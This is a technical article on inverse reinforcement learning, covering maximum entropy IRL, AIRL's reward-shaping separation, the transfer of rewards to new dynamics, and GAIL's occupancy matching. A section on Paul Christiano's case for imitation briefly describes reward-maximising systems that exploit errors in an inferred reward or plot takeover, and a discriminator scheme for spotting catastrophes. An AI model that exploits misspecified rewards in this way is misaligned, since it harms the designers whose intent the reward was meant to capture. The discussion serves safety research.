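# Inverse reinforcement learning and localised reward functions: what demonstrations can and cannot teach

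## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and four ways the result can be local

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from a record of an expert's behaviour. The reward function scores situations and actions, and the aim is to find scores that would explain what the expert did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody supplies the reward function, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

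Writing down a reward by hand is often hard. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could specify how much weight each factor should get. Copying an expert's path doesn't work either, because the traffic is different every time. A reward inferred from the expert might also apply to traffic the expert never met.

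Whether it does so in practice is much less clear. An expert encounters only some situations, works in one environment, and shows only a few of the many good ways to do the job. A learning algorithm can fit these demonstrations with a reward that gives poor guidance anywhere else.

### States, actions and returns

IRL researchers mostly work with Markov decision processes, which are models of decisions taken in sequence. At each step the world is in a state s, an agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. These transition probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A reward function r(s, a) scores state-action pairs, though some authors score states alone and others include the next state. The agent tries to maximise the return,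 which is the sum of the scores over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later scores:

return = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The occupancy measure of a policy, d(s, a), is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with the same discount on later visits:

d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Some authors, including Kang (2026) in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, multiply this by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to one. The occupancy measure is useful because a policy's expected return is the sum of d(s, a) times r(s, a) over all pairs. A score on a pair that the policy never reaches therefore has zero weight, so changing it from one to minus a million would not change the policy's return.

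A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an expert, also called the demonstrator. The designer is the person whose wishes the system should serve. The demonstrator and the designer can be the same person, but they don't have to be. For example, when a company trains a car on its customers' driving, the customers are the demonstrators, but none of them designed the car.

### Too many rewards fit

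Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert behaves optimally and asked for the set of all rewards under which that is true. For a world with finitely many states the answer is a list of linear inequalities, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes the expert's action in every state, let Pₐ be the same matrix for some other action a, and let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action,

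(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the expected return from each state if the agent keeps following the expert. The first bracket compares where the expert's action and the alternative lead. So the inequality means that replacing a single action would not increase the expected return.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because it makes every action equally good, and a large family of less trivial rewards passes too. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences of their own. Their method chooses the reward that puts the expert's action as far as possible ahead of the next-best one, and it penalises large rewards, so most states end up with none. These heuristics are sensible and make the problem easy to solve by linear programming, but they come from the researchers, not the demonstrations. A demonstrator may have many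 finely balanced concerns and still produce the same data.

Abbeel and Ng kept the idea of a margin but aimed only to match the expert's performance, not to identify the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. If μ(π) is the discounted feature totals that a policy π accumulates on average, then its expected return is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same totals earn the same return whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore match the expert's performance by matching its feature totals, without knowing the weights, provided the features cover what the expert wants.

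In each round, their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below a small tolerance ε. At least one policy on the list then performs within ε of the expert on the expert's unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that the algorithm need not recover that reward. The weights in each round only distinguish the expert from the policies tried so far.

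Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both approaches have problems when the expert is imperfect. If a driver sometimes takes a silly turn, there may be no reward under which the recorded driving is clearly better than every alternative, so the margin method can't find a good one. Feature matching still works, but only by mixing several policies, and many different mixtures give the same feature totals. Abbeel and Ng offered no way to choose among them.

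### Maximum entropy

For a path τ, f(τ) is the sum of the features along it (without discounting, for simplicity), and f̃ is the average of these sums in the demonstrations. Many probability distributions P over paths have the same average, Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference between paths beyond what matching f̃ requires.

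The solution takes two lines. Attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraint and another, η, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + η = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over all paths. The multipliers have turned into reward weights, and θ · f(τ) is the return of the path. In other words, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(return). Two paths with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

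Some earlier methods did not assign equal probability to paths with equal returns. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that assigns probability one action at a time gives the separate path a half and the other two a quarter each, purely because of where the paths fork.

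It remains to find θ. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature count under the model. The gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the weights, is therefore

f̃ − Σ P(τ | θ) f(τ)

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the learner's. If the learner makes more left turns than the expert, the weight on left turns goes down. Learning stops when the counts agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

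The derivation assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the entropy of whole paths includes the environment's randomness, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the standard fix, which is to count only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The gradient keeps the same form.

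### Four routes for a cup

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a kitchen and can take route A, B, C or D. The designer is fine with routes A, B and C, but on route D the robot knocks over a vase and breaks it. The expert makes four trips, three by A and one by B.

The most flexible reward gives each route its own free score, so the "feature counts" are the shares of trips. If all four scores begin at zero, the learner takes each route a quarter of the time, and the gradient is +0.5 for A (0.75 minus 0.25), zero for B, and −0.25 for both C and D. As A's score rises, the learner takes B less often than the expert does, so B's score begins to rise too. The scores for C and D keep falling because the expert's count for each is zero and the learner's is always slightly above zero. The gradient reaches zero only when the learner's probabilities equal the expert's, which means scores of log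 0.75 for A and log 0.25 for B (adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities), with the scores for C and D tending to minus infinity.

| Route | Acceptable to the designer? | Expert's share of trips | Score with one free score per route | Score with the single feature "vase broken" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.75 | log 0.75 ≈ −0.29 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 0.25 | log 0.25 ≈ −1.39 | 0 |
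| C | Yes | 0 | Falls without limit | 0 |
| D | No | 0 | Falls without limit | Falls without limit |

The scores for C and D fall together at every step. The algorithm's only information about either route is that the expert did not take it, so it cannot distinguish a harmless route from one that breaks a vase. Regularisation, which Ziebart and colleagues use to stop weights growing too large, would keep the scores finite, but they would still be equal.

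We also learn little from the scores for A and B. They are the logarithms of the expert's probabilities, so this "reward" is the expert's policy in another notation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that using the logarithm of the policy as a reward reproduces any observed behaviour perfectly.

The designer is happy with both routes, so it is also unclear why A should score higher than B. Maximum entropy attributes the single trip by B to randomness in the expert's choices. Economists have long used a model with the same mathematics, called dynamic discrete choice, in which the person always picks the best option but the observer can't see part of the payoff. For example, someone might have been standing in the way of route A that day. Kang proves that, with matching assumptions about the size of the randomness, the two models predict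 the same data, so no number of recorded trips could show which explanation is true.

We can replace the four free scores with a single feature, "vase broken", which is 1 for route D and 0 for the others. The expert never breaks the vase and the learner sometimes does, so the weight on the feature falls and D becomes ever less likely. A, B and C all score zero, so the learner comes to take each a third of the time. It accepts route C, which the expert never showed, and avoids D because D breaks the vase.

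The demonstrations are the same four trips as before. Only the choice of feature changed the result, and the demonstrations don't support that choice. The free scores give the expert's trips an average log-probability of about −0.56. The vase feature gives them −1.10, because it puts a third of its probability on a route the expert never took. Suppose routes C and D both pass a window, and the designer does not care about windows. The single feature "passes the window" would penalise both routes and score −0.69, a better fit than the vase feature. Choosing features by how well they fit the data would therefore reject the vase feature, even though it is the one that captures the task.

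Good features can still help a learned reward carry over to new cases. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, over a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They described each segment by road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn, 22 counts in all, and used a fifth of the trips to learn one set of weights for these features rather than a separate score for each segment. On the remaining 7,403 trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average, against 75% for a maximum-margin method and 72% for a model in which drivers take the fastest road. The weights clearly carried over to trips outside the training data, but those trips were by the same group of drivers in the same city. The test also measured how well the method predicted what drivers do, not whether other routes would have suited the passengers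 just as well.

### Four senses of "local"

A localised reward is informative only within a narrow range, and the range can be narrow in four ways. Papers seldom call this "local". They usually describe it as overfitting, policy dependence or poor transfer, depending on the kind.

A reward can be local to the demonstrated states. The kitchen expert never spills anything, so the demonstrations don't include what to do after a spill, and the scores of the states that follow one depend on how the features or the neural network happen to extrapolate. Gleave and Toyer observe that rewards which agree with the same demonstrations can lead to different best policies, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count generalisation to such states among the main challenges of the field. If the expert chose well,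 the learner can infer that a detour into these states was not worth making. This puts an upper bound on how good they can be but no lower bound, and a learner that has drifted into unfamiliar states needs to know which of several bad ones is the least bad.

The range can also depend on the current policy, meaning how the learner was behaving when the algorithm computed the reward. Abbeel and Ng's weights are a mild case, since they mark differences from policies already tried. The effect is stronger in adversarial methods such as GAIL, where the reward is the output of a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the learner's. If the learner always takes route A, any trip by route B must have come from the expert, so an ideal discriminator scores B above A, even though the expert takes A three times as often. Once the learner splits its trips in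 the same proportion as the expert, trips by A and B are equally likely to be the expert's, so both routes get the same score. A new learner trained from scratch on either set of scores would not learn the expert's preference for A.

Locality to the demonstration environment shows up when something in the world changes. If someone moves the vase onto route A, the free scores still send the robot down route A, while the "vase broken" feature steers it away. There is a subtler form of this, which involves potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

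r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change of this kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

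The cancellation depends on knowing the next state. Many IRL methods learn a reward r(s, a) that omits the next state s′, so the shaping term has to be an average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities in the demonstration environment. Rawat and Rust point out that such a reward gives the right behaviour under the original transition probabilities but can give the wrong behaviour under others. For example, it might reward the robot for turning left at the fridge because that led towards the table in the old kitchen. If the designer moves the table, the robot is still rewarded for turning left.

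Finally, a reward can be local to the behaviour shown. A policy is acceptable if the designer would count it as doing the task, whether or not the expert showed it. Google DeepMind (2021), in a summary of research on which tasks a reward can express, lists a set of acceptable policies as one way to define a task. The kitchen task defined this way is "A, B or C", and a reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores above every unacceptable one. The free scores fail because they give C and D the same score.

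More data from the same expert would not fix this. Ten thousand more trips would give a more precise estimate of the 0.75, but C would still rank last. The problem can also occur without unfamiliar states. Even if Route C only crossed floor that A and B already cover, in a new order, a method that rewards resemblance to the expert could still score it lower.

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters, mostly because they want different things from IRL. Some want to recover the expert's reward itself, since a reward can still specify the task in new settings where a copied policy would fail. Others want only to match the expert's behaviour and treat the learned reward as a means to that end. On a more recent view, the learner's behaviour only needs to fall within a set of acceptable behaviours. Sceptics doubt that behaviour, however well modelled, is good evidence of what people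 want.

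## The view that a recovered reward carries the task to new settings

In 2000, Ng and Russell made the classic case for recovering a reward, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). Abbeel and Ng repeated the phrase in 2004 and added that all of reinforcement learning presupposes this claim. On this view, a reward is shorter than a policy and stays valid when a change in the environment makes the policy useless.

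A reward can be much shorter than a policy. One of Abbeel and Ng's test worlds is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a policy has to give a move for each of 16,384 cells. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square regions, gave every cell in a region the same reward, and set that reward to zero for about nine regions in ten. About half a dozen numbers therefore describe the task, and a planner that knows how moves work can calculate a policy from them. They also note that researchers in biology have explained complicated limb movements in primates with a simple reward for smoothness. But a reward is short partly because it contains nothing about how the world works, so anyone who uses it in a new setting needs a model of that setting or a chance to practise there.

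On this view, a reward can be used to plan again in a new environment, whereas a policy is fitted to the old one. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data can't show what people would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax, then calculated their choices under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut carbon emissions. These are predictions rather than observed results, but a model that only copied existing behaviour could not have produced them.

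The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. A team used 110 million trips to fit a reward for routes, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The reward has 360 million parameters, so it is not succinct, but it is useful because a planner can apply it to trips outside the data.

### A reward that fails when the world changes

All this assumes that the recovered reward is the expert's own, or at least equivalent to it in the new setting. The assumption fails for the robot that keeps turning left at the fridge after the table has moved, and a smaller example shows the arithmetic.

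An agent starts at a junction and can go left to a place L, which earns 0, or right to a place R, which earns 1. From either place, one more step earns 0 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

If we add potential shaping with Φ(L) = 10 and Φ = 0 everywhere else, going left scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, going right still scores 1, and leaving L scores −10. The return for left is 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 and the return for right is 1, as before. The original and shaped rewards explain the expert equally well, so an IRL algorithm may produce either.

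Then someone swaps the destinations, so that left leads to R and right leads to L. Moving right is still correct, because the true reward is for the move itself.

| Choice | True return, before and after the swap | Shaped return before the swap | Shaped return after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 − 9 = −8 |

An agent trained on the shaped reward now goes left. The reward function still gives 9 for the action "left", but left no longer leads to L, where a reward of −10 used to offset the 9.

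A reward that takes the next state as an input avoids this, because the 9 then goes to whichever action leads to L, which is now "right". But it has a different weakness, which is that it is sensitive to the discount factor. With the original destinations and a discount factor lowered to 0.5, left is worth 9 + 0.5 × (−10) = 4, while right is worth 1.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how experts choose, even unlimited demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee a reward that gives the correct optimal policy under different dynamics. The same is true for a different discount factor, for any model in which reward shaping leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. A guarantee requires restricting which rewards the algorithm may consider.

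### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed restricting the reward to states alone. They illustrate the problem with a loop of three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. A visit to A is worth 1 and a visit to B is worth −1. A reward of 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same behaviour. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent with this second reward keeps choosing a and so keeps visiting B. A reward on states alone would still be correct after the swap, because the expert in this example cares about the place and not the move.

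Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does. AIRL's discriminator gives the probability that a step from s to s′ by action a came from the expert, and it has a special form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

Training adjusts only f. The policy's own probability π(a | s) enters as a known number. The policy's reward is the log-odds of the discriminator:

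log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s)

The term −log π(a | s) is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its actions while it maximises f.

If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert and the best possible discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. This is why Fu and colleagues consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. In AIRL, D = ½ means that exp f equals π, so f is the logarithm of the expert's policy. That is not yet an improvement on the free scores in the kitchen, which were also log-probabilities. But for a maximum-entropy expert the logarithm has a useful structure. Let V(s) be the return that the expert can expect from state s onwards, including the entropy bonus. If each action has one certain outcome s′, and the true reward r depends only on the state, then

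log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the true reward plus a shaping term with V as the potential. Fu and colleagues therefore gave f the same form:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The hope is that g ends up as the reward and h as the shaping, so that one can keep g for the new environment and discard h.

The split only works if g cannot depend on the action. Otherwise one could choose any h, set g(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γh(s′) + h(s), and still get the right f. With h = 0, for example, g would be the log-policy again. Fu and colleagues also prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state too.

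### The conditions of the theorem

Kang sets out what AIRL needs in order to recover the true reward, assuming that the expert really does choose as the maximum-entropy model describes:

1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. Both g and h depend only on the state.
3. Each action in each state has exactly one outcome.
4. Every state can come next after some state, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.
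5. Training reaches the exact equilibrium, so that f equals the log of the expert's policy on every possible transition.

Under these conditions g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c and h(s) = V(s) + c, where c is some constant.

The proof is short. Set the two expressions above equal and write Δ for h − V. For every transition,

[g(s) − r(s) − Δ(s)] + γΔ(s′) = 0

The bracket depends only on the current state, so Δ must have the same value at every state that could come next. The links extend this equality to all states in the environment, so Δ is a constant c, and the equation gives g − r = (1 − γ)c.

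Fu and colleagues' own loop fails the fourth condition. A and B are linked through S, but no state leads to both S and A. As a result, a reward of 5 for S, −4 for A and −6 for B explains the expert's behaviour as well as the true values of 0, 1 and −1 do. Under either reward, a round trip totals 1 through A and −1 through B, ignoring discounting, as Fu and colleagues do. If the agent can also wait at S in a new environment, waiting scores 5 per step under the learned reward, while going round by A averages 0.5. The agent therefore waits forever and earns nothing under the true reward. If the expert could also have waited at S, S would lead to all three states and the condition would hold.

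The leftover constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but if the agent can end the task, adding a constant to every step's reward changes how attractive it is to finish. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's training data omit whatever follows the end of an episode, so the algorithm cannot learn a reward for it. They also cite a finding that a fixed positive reward for every step until the episode ends is enough to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, look competent. Good performance on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has recovered any of the true reward.

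### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a new policy trained on it under different transition probabilities was optimal. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the new policy did only slightly better than random.

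Two larger experiments followed the same plan. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round a wall, on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and for the test the researchers disabled and shrank its two front legs. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports scores averaged over five runs, and higher is better. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

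| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, g on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, g on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, policy moved without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL did almost as well as the true reward. The ant scored only about 41% of what it scored with the true reward, but it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a way of moving that no demonstration had included.

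The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is the most informative, because they differ only in what g may depend on. The GAIL result is less informative, because GAIL's policy was used unchanged in the new environment, while AIRL's could be trained there. GAN-GCL had already done badly on most of the original tasks, so its scores are weak evidence about transfer.

Some of AIRL's success may come from choices outside the theorem. Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a neural network for h, which limits how complicated the reward can be. They also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds to make the reward less local to the current policy, though they describe this as only a partial remedy.

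Later results were mixed. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) list several papers that got poor transfer from AIRL, and they attribute this partly to the training algorithm. Soft actor-critic, which has its own entropy bonus, helps AIRL imitate the expert better. But if the expert had no such bonus, the learned reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the dynamics of the original environment. Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that lacks the bonus, and using soft actor-critic only to train the new policy. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tests of this method on harder mazes and on an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards learned in two different mazes worked about equally well in the same new maze, which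 suggests that they didn't depend much on the maze they were learned in.

### Tasks that break the conditions

Few real tasks meet all five conditions, partly because most involve some randomness. Suppose a driver turns into a street that is sometimes clear and sometimes jammed. The log-probability of turning is a single number, but h(s′) should differ between the two outcomes, so f can't be right for both and is at best right on average. Kang shows that even then, some shaping can remain in g unless the available actions lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of outcomes.

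In any task that moves strictly from one stage to the next, states at different stages are not linked. In a board game where every turn adds one piece, for example, a position with five pieces and a position with six can never follow the same position. Including a clock reading in the state has the same effect. A starting point to which the agent can never return is also not linked to any other state, because no state leads to it.

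Fu and colleagues also stated a version of their theorem that allows random outcomes, with linked states as the only condition on the dynamics, but that condition isn't sufficient. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the counterexample of a world with a single action, in which any state can follow any other. All the states are linked, but the expert has no choices, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward.

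Zhang and colleagues propose a different test. They require the rank of P − I to be one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. The single-action world passes too, so this test can't be sufficient either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the condition in practice, because the true dynamics are unknown.

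Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which a reward recovered from one expert's demonstrations can still transfer when the dynamics change slightly. For larger changes, researchers now collect demonstrations under several different dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose those dynamics so that fewer demonstrations are needed. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, still describe reward transfer as unreliable for unseen combinations of dynamics and goals.

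### When the true reward depends on actions

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out many ordinary preferences about how things are done. For example, a passenger may care how hard the car brakes, and a patient may care whether the doctor asks before starting treatment.

At the junction, the true reward was for going right. A state-only reward can also explain the expert's choice by giving R a score of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, which is worth 1 after discounting. When the destinations swap, this reward sends the agent left, towards R, so AIRL's restriction leads to the same mistake as the shaped reward did. Going left would have been correct if the expert had wanted to be at R. The demonstrations are identical in the two cases, so they cannot show which reward is right, and AIRL's restriction amounts to assuming that the expert wanted to be at R.

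The state could include the last action, so that "at R, having gone right" has its own score. After the swap, however, the agent can only reach "at R, having gone left" or "at L, having gone right", and the demonstrations contain neither.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance even when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, Fu and colleagues' expert scored 1811.2. AIRL scored 1839.8 when g could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not. One possible reason is that the usual reward for this task includes a penalty for effort, which depends on actions. *Pre-Estimation Checks*, part of the documentation for the econirl software package, warns of an extreme case. If only the actions matter to the expert, a state-only reward gives every action the same immediate payoff, and the learned policy moves towards choosing actions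 at random.

Economists usually let rewards depend on actions and remove the ambiguity in another way. In the standard example, John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, a manager can replace an engine or keep running it, and the economist treats the cost of a new engine as known. Kang shows that if the payoff of one such "anchor" action is known in every state, the other payoffs follow. The expert's log-probabilities give the difference in long-run value between the anchor and each other action. The known payoff turns these differences into absolute values, and subtracting the discounted future value leaves r(s, a). The method allows random outcomes and doesn't need linked states, but it requires the transition probabilities.

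Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. The anchor matters more for transfer. If the assumed payoff is wrong, the recovered reward can differ from the true one by a shaping term that cancels only under the old dynamics, and the agent can make the junction mistake again. A bus company can look up the price of an engine, but it is much less clear which action of a household robot or a self-driving car has a payoff known in advance.

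## The view that matching the expert's behaviour is enough

Recovering a reward that transfers takes strong assumptions about the world and the expert. A learner that only has to do the expert's job in the expert's environment may not need the reward, because it can copy the behaviour instead.

The argument for copying rests on the occupancy measure, which fixes a policy's expected return under any given reward. If the learner's occupancy measure d_π equals the expert's, d_E, then

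Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a) = Σ d_E(s, a) r(s, a)

for every reward function r on states and actions. This covers the expert's true reward, any other reward that explains the same demonstrations, and the designer's own reward if that is different again. Nobody has to choose among them. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee was similar, but it held only if the chosen features covered what the expert wanted. This one needs no features.

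The match doesn't have to be perfect either. If the absolute differences between d_π and d_E add up to δ, and no score is larger than R in absolute value, the two returns differ by at most δR. This bound is reassuring when all the scores are of similar size, but if the designer scores a broken vase at minus a million, a very small mismatch can still greatly reduce the return.

The guarantee also covers only rewards that score one state-action pair at a time. Suppose switching drugs is dangerous, so a doctor keeps half of her patients on drug X for two weeks and the other half on drug Y. If the recorded state is only the week number, a learner that picks a drug at random each week has the same occupancy measure as the doctor, but it switches half of the patients. Adding the previous drug to the state solves this, but someone has to know that the previous drug matters.

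### Why copying might be safer

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a separate argument for imitation in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog on controlling AI. He considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so we can be confident that it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. A system that maximises an inferred reward lacks this limit because it searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that no demonstrator has shown. It can therefore find cases where the inferred reward is wrong.

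Christiano later described a way to train such a system in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A human and an AI system both attempt a task, and a second AI system guesses which of them produced each result. The first system is trained only to pass for the human. Within this procedure, only the human's own decisions optimise for effects on the outside world, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely. A human would also be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so if the second system recognised one, it could treat it as evidence that the first system was responsible.

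One objection is that a system that copies an expert can't outperform the expert. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano agrees that Abbeel and Ng's method never will, and says it will also reproduce every quirk that its features can measure. He answers that the expert can use AI tools while demonstrating, so the system can copy behaviour that is better than anything a person could do alone.

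Christiano is more troubled by cases where the machine can't copy the human exactly. Suppose a person stacking blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks slowly. The designer wants the slow, successful stack, which no demonstration contains. Christiano concludes that a real imitator isn't guaranteed to avoid doing things its user wouldn't do, and that we wouldn't even want that guarantee. His partial remedy, "meeting halfway", is for the human to look for a way of doing the task that the machine can also manage, such as stacking slowly.

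### From IRL to a classifier

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) turns occupancy matching into a practical algorithm. Ho and Ermon began by asking why anyone should learn a reward if the goal is to imitate the expert. Many IRL algorithms run a full round of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the reward, and researchers often judge them by the final policy.

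Ho and Ermon worked with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Written with rewards, their starting point is a form of maximum-entropy IRL that chooses r to maximise

Σ d_E r − max over π of [Σ d_π r + H(π)] − ψ(r)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy's choices, and ψ(r) is a regulariser, which penalises some reward functions more than others. The algorithm searches for a reward under which the expert scores well compared with the best other policy, where the other policy's score includes a bonus for randomness. Reinforcement learning on that reward then produces the learner's policy.

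We can write both stages as one problem, in which the reward maximises and the policy minimises the same quantity:

Σ (d_E − d_π) r − H(π) − ψ(r)

This quantity is concave in the reward and convex in the learner's occupancy measure, so it makes no difference which of the two we optimise first. If we fix the policy and optimise the reward, the best achievable value depends only on the gap between the occupancy measures. Call it

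ψ*(d_E − d_π) = max over r of [Σ (d_E − d_π) r − ψ(r)]

The final policy is therefore the one that minimises ψ*(d_E − d_π) − H(π), which no longer contains the reward. IRL followed by reinforcement learning is an indirect way of bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, and the regulariser determines what counts as close.

If ψ is constant, the two measures must match exactly. If they differ on any state-action pair, a large enough reward or penalty on that pair makes the difference count as heavily as we like. The rewards act as multipliers that enforce the match, just as the weights θ did in the maximum-entropy method. But exact matching is a bad idea with limited data. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves out almost every state-action pair, and the learner would have to avoid all of those pairs just because the sample was small. Restricting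 r to weighted sums of features gives a version of Abbeel and Ng's method, which can handle large environments but imitates badly if the features are poor.

Ho and Ermon chose a regulariser between these extremes. It allows only positive rewards, and it is an average over the expert's state-action pairs:

ψ(r) = Σ d_E g(r), where g(r) = r − log(1 − e^(−r))

When we put this into the definition of ψ*, the two terms in d_E r cancel, which leaves

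max over r of Σ [d_E log(1 − e^(−r)) − d_π r]

Now define D = 1 − e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1 whenever r is positive. Then r = −log(1 − D), and the expression becomes

max over D of Σ [d_E log D + d_π log(1 − D)]

This is the standard objective for training a classifier to output 1 on the expert's pairs and 0 on the learner's. The classifier is the discriminator, and −log(1 − D) is the reward it gives the learner. (Ho and Ermon labelled the learner 1 and the expert 0. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that most current software does the opposite, as here.)

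With the best possible discriminator, the expression equals a constant plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. If m is the average of the two, this divergence is

Σ d_E log(d_E / m) + Σ d_π log(d_π / m)

If we scale each measure to sum to one, the divergence is zero when the measures are identical and reaches its maximum of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 when they don't overlap.

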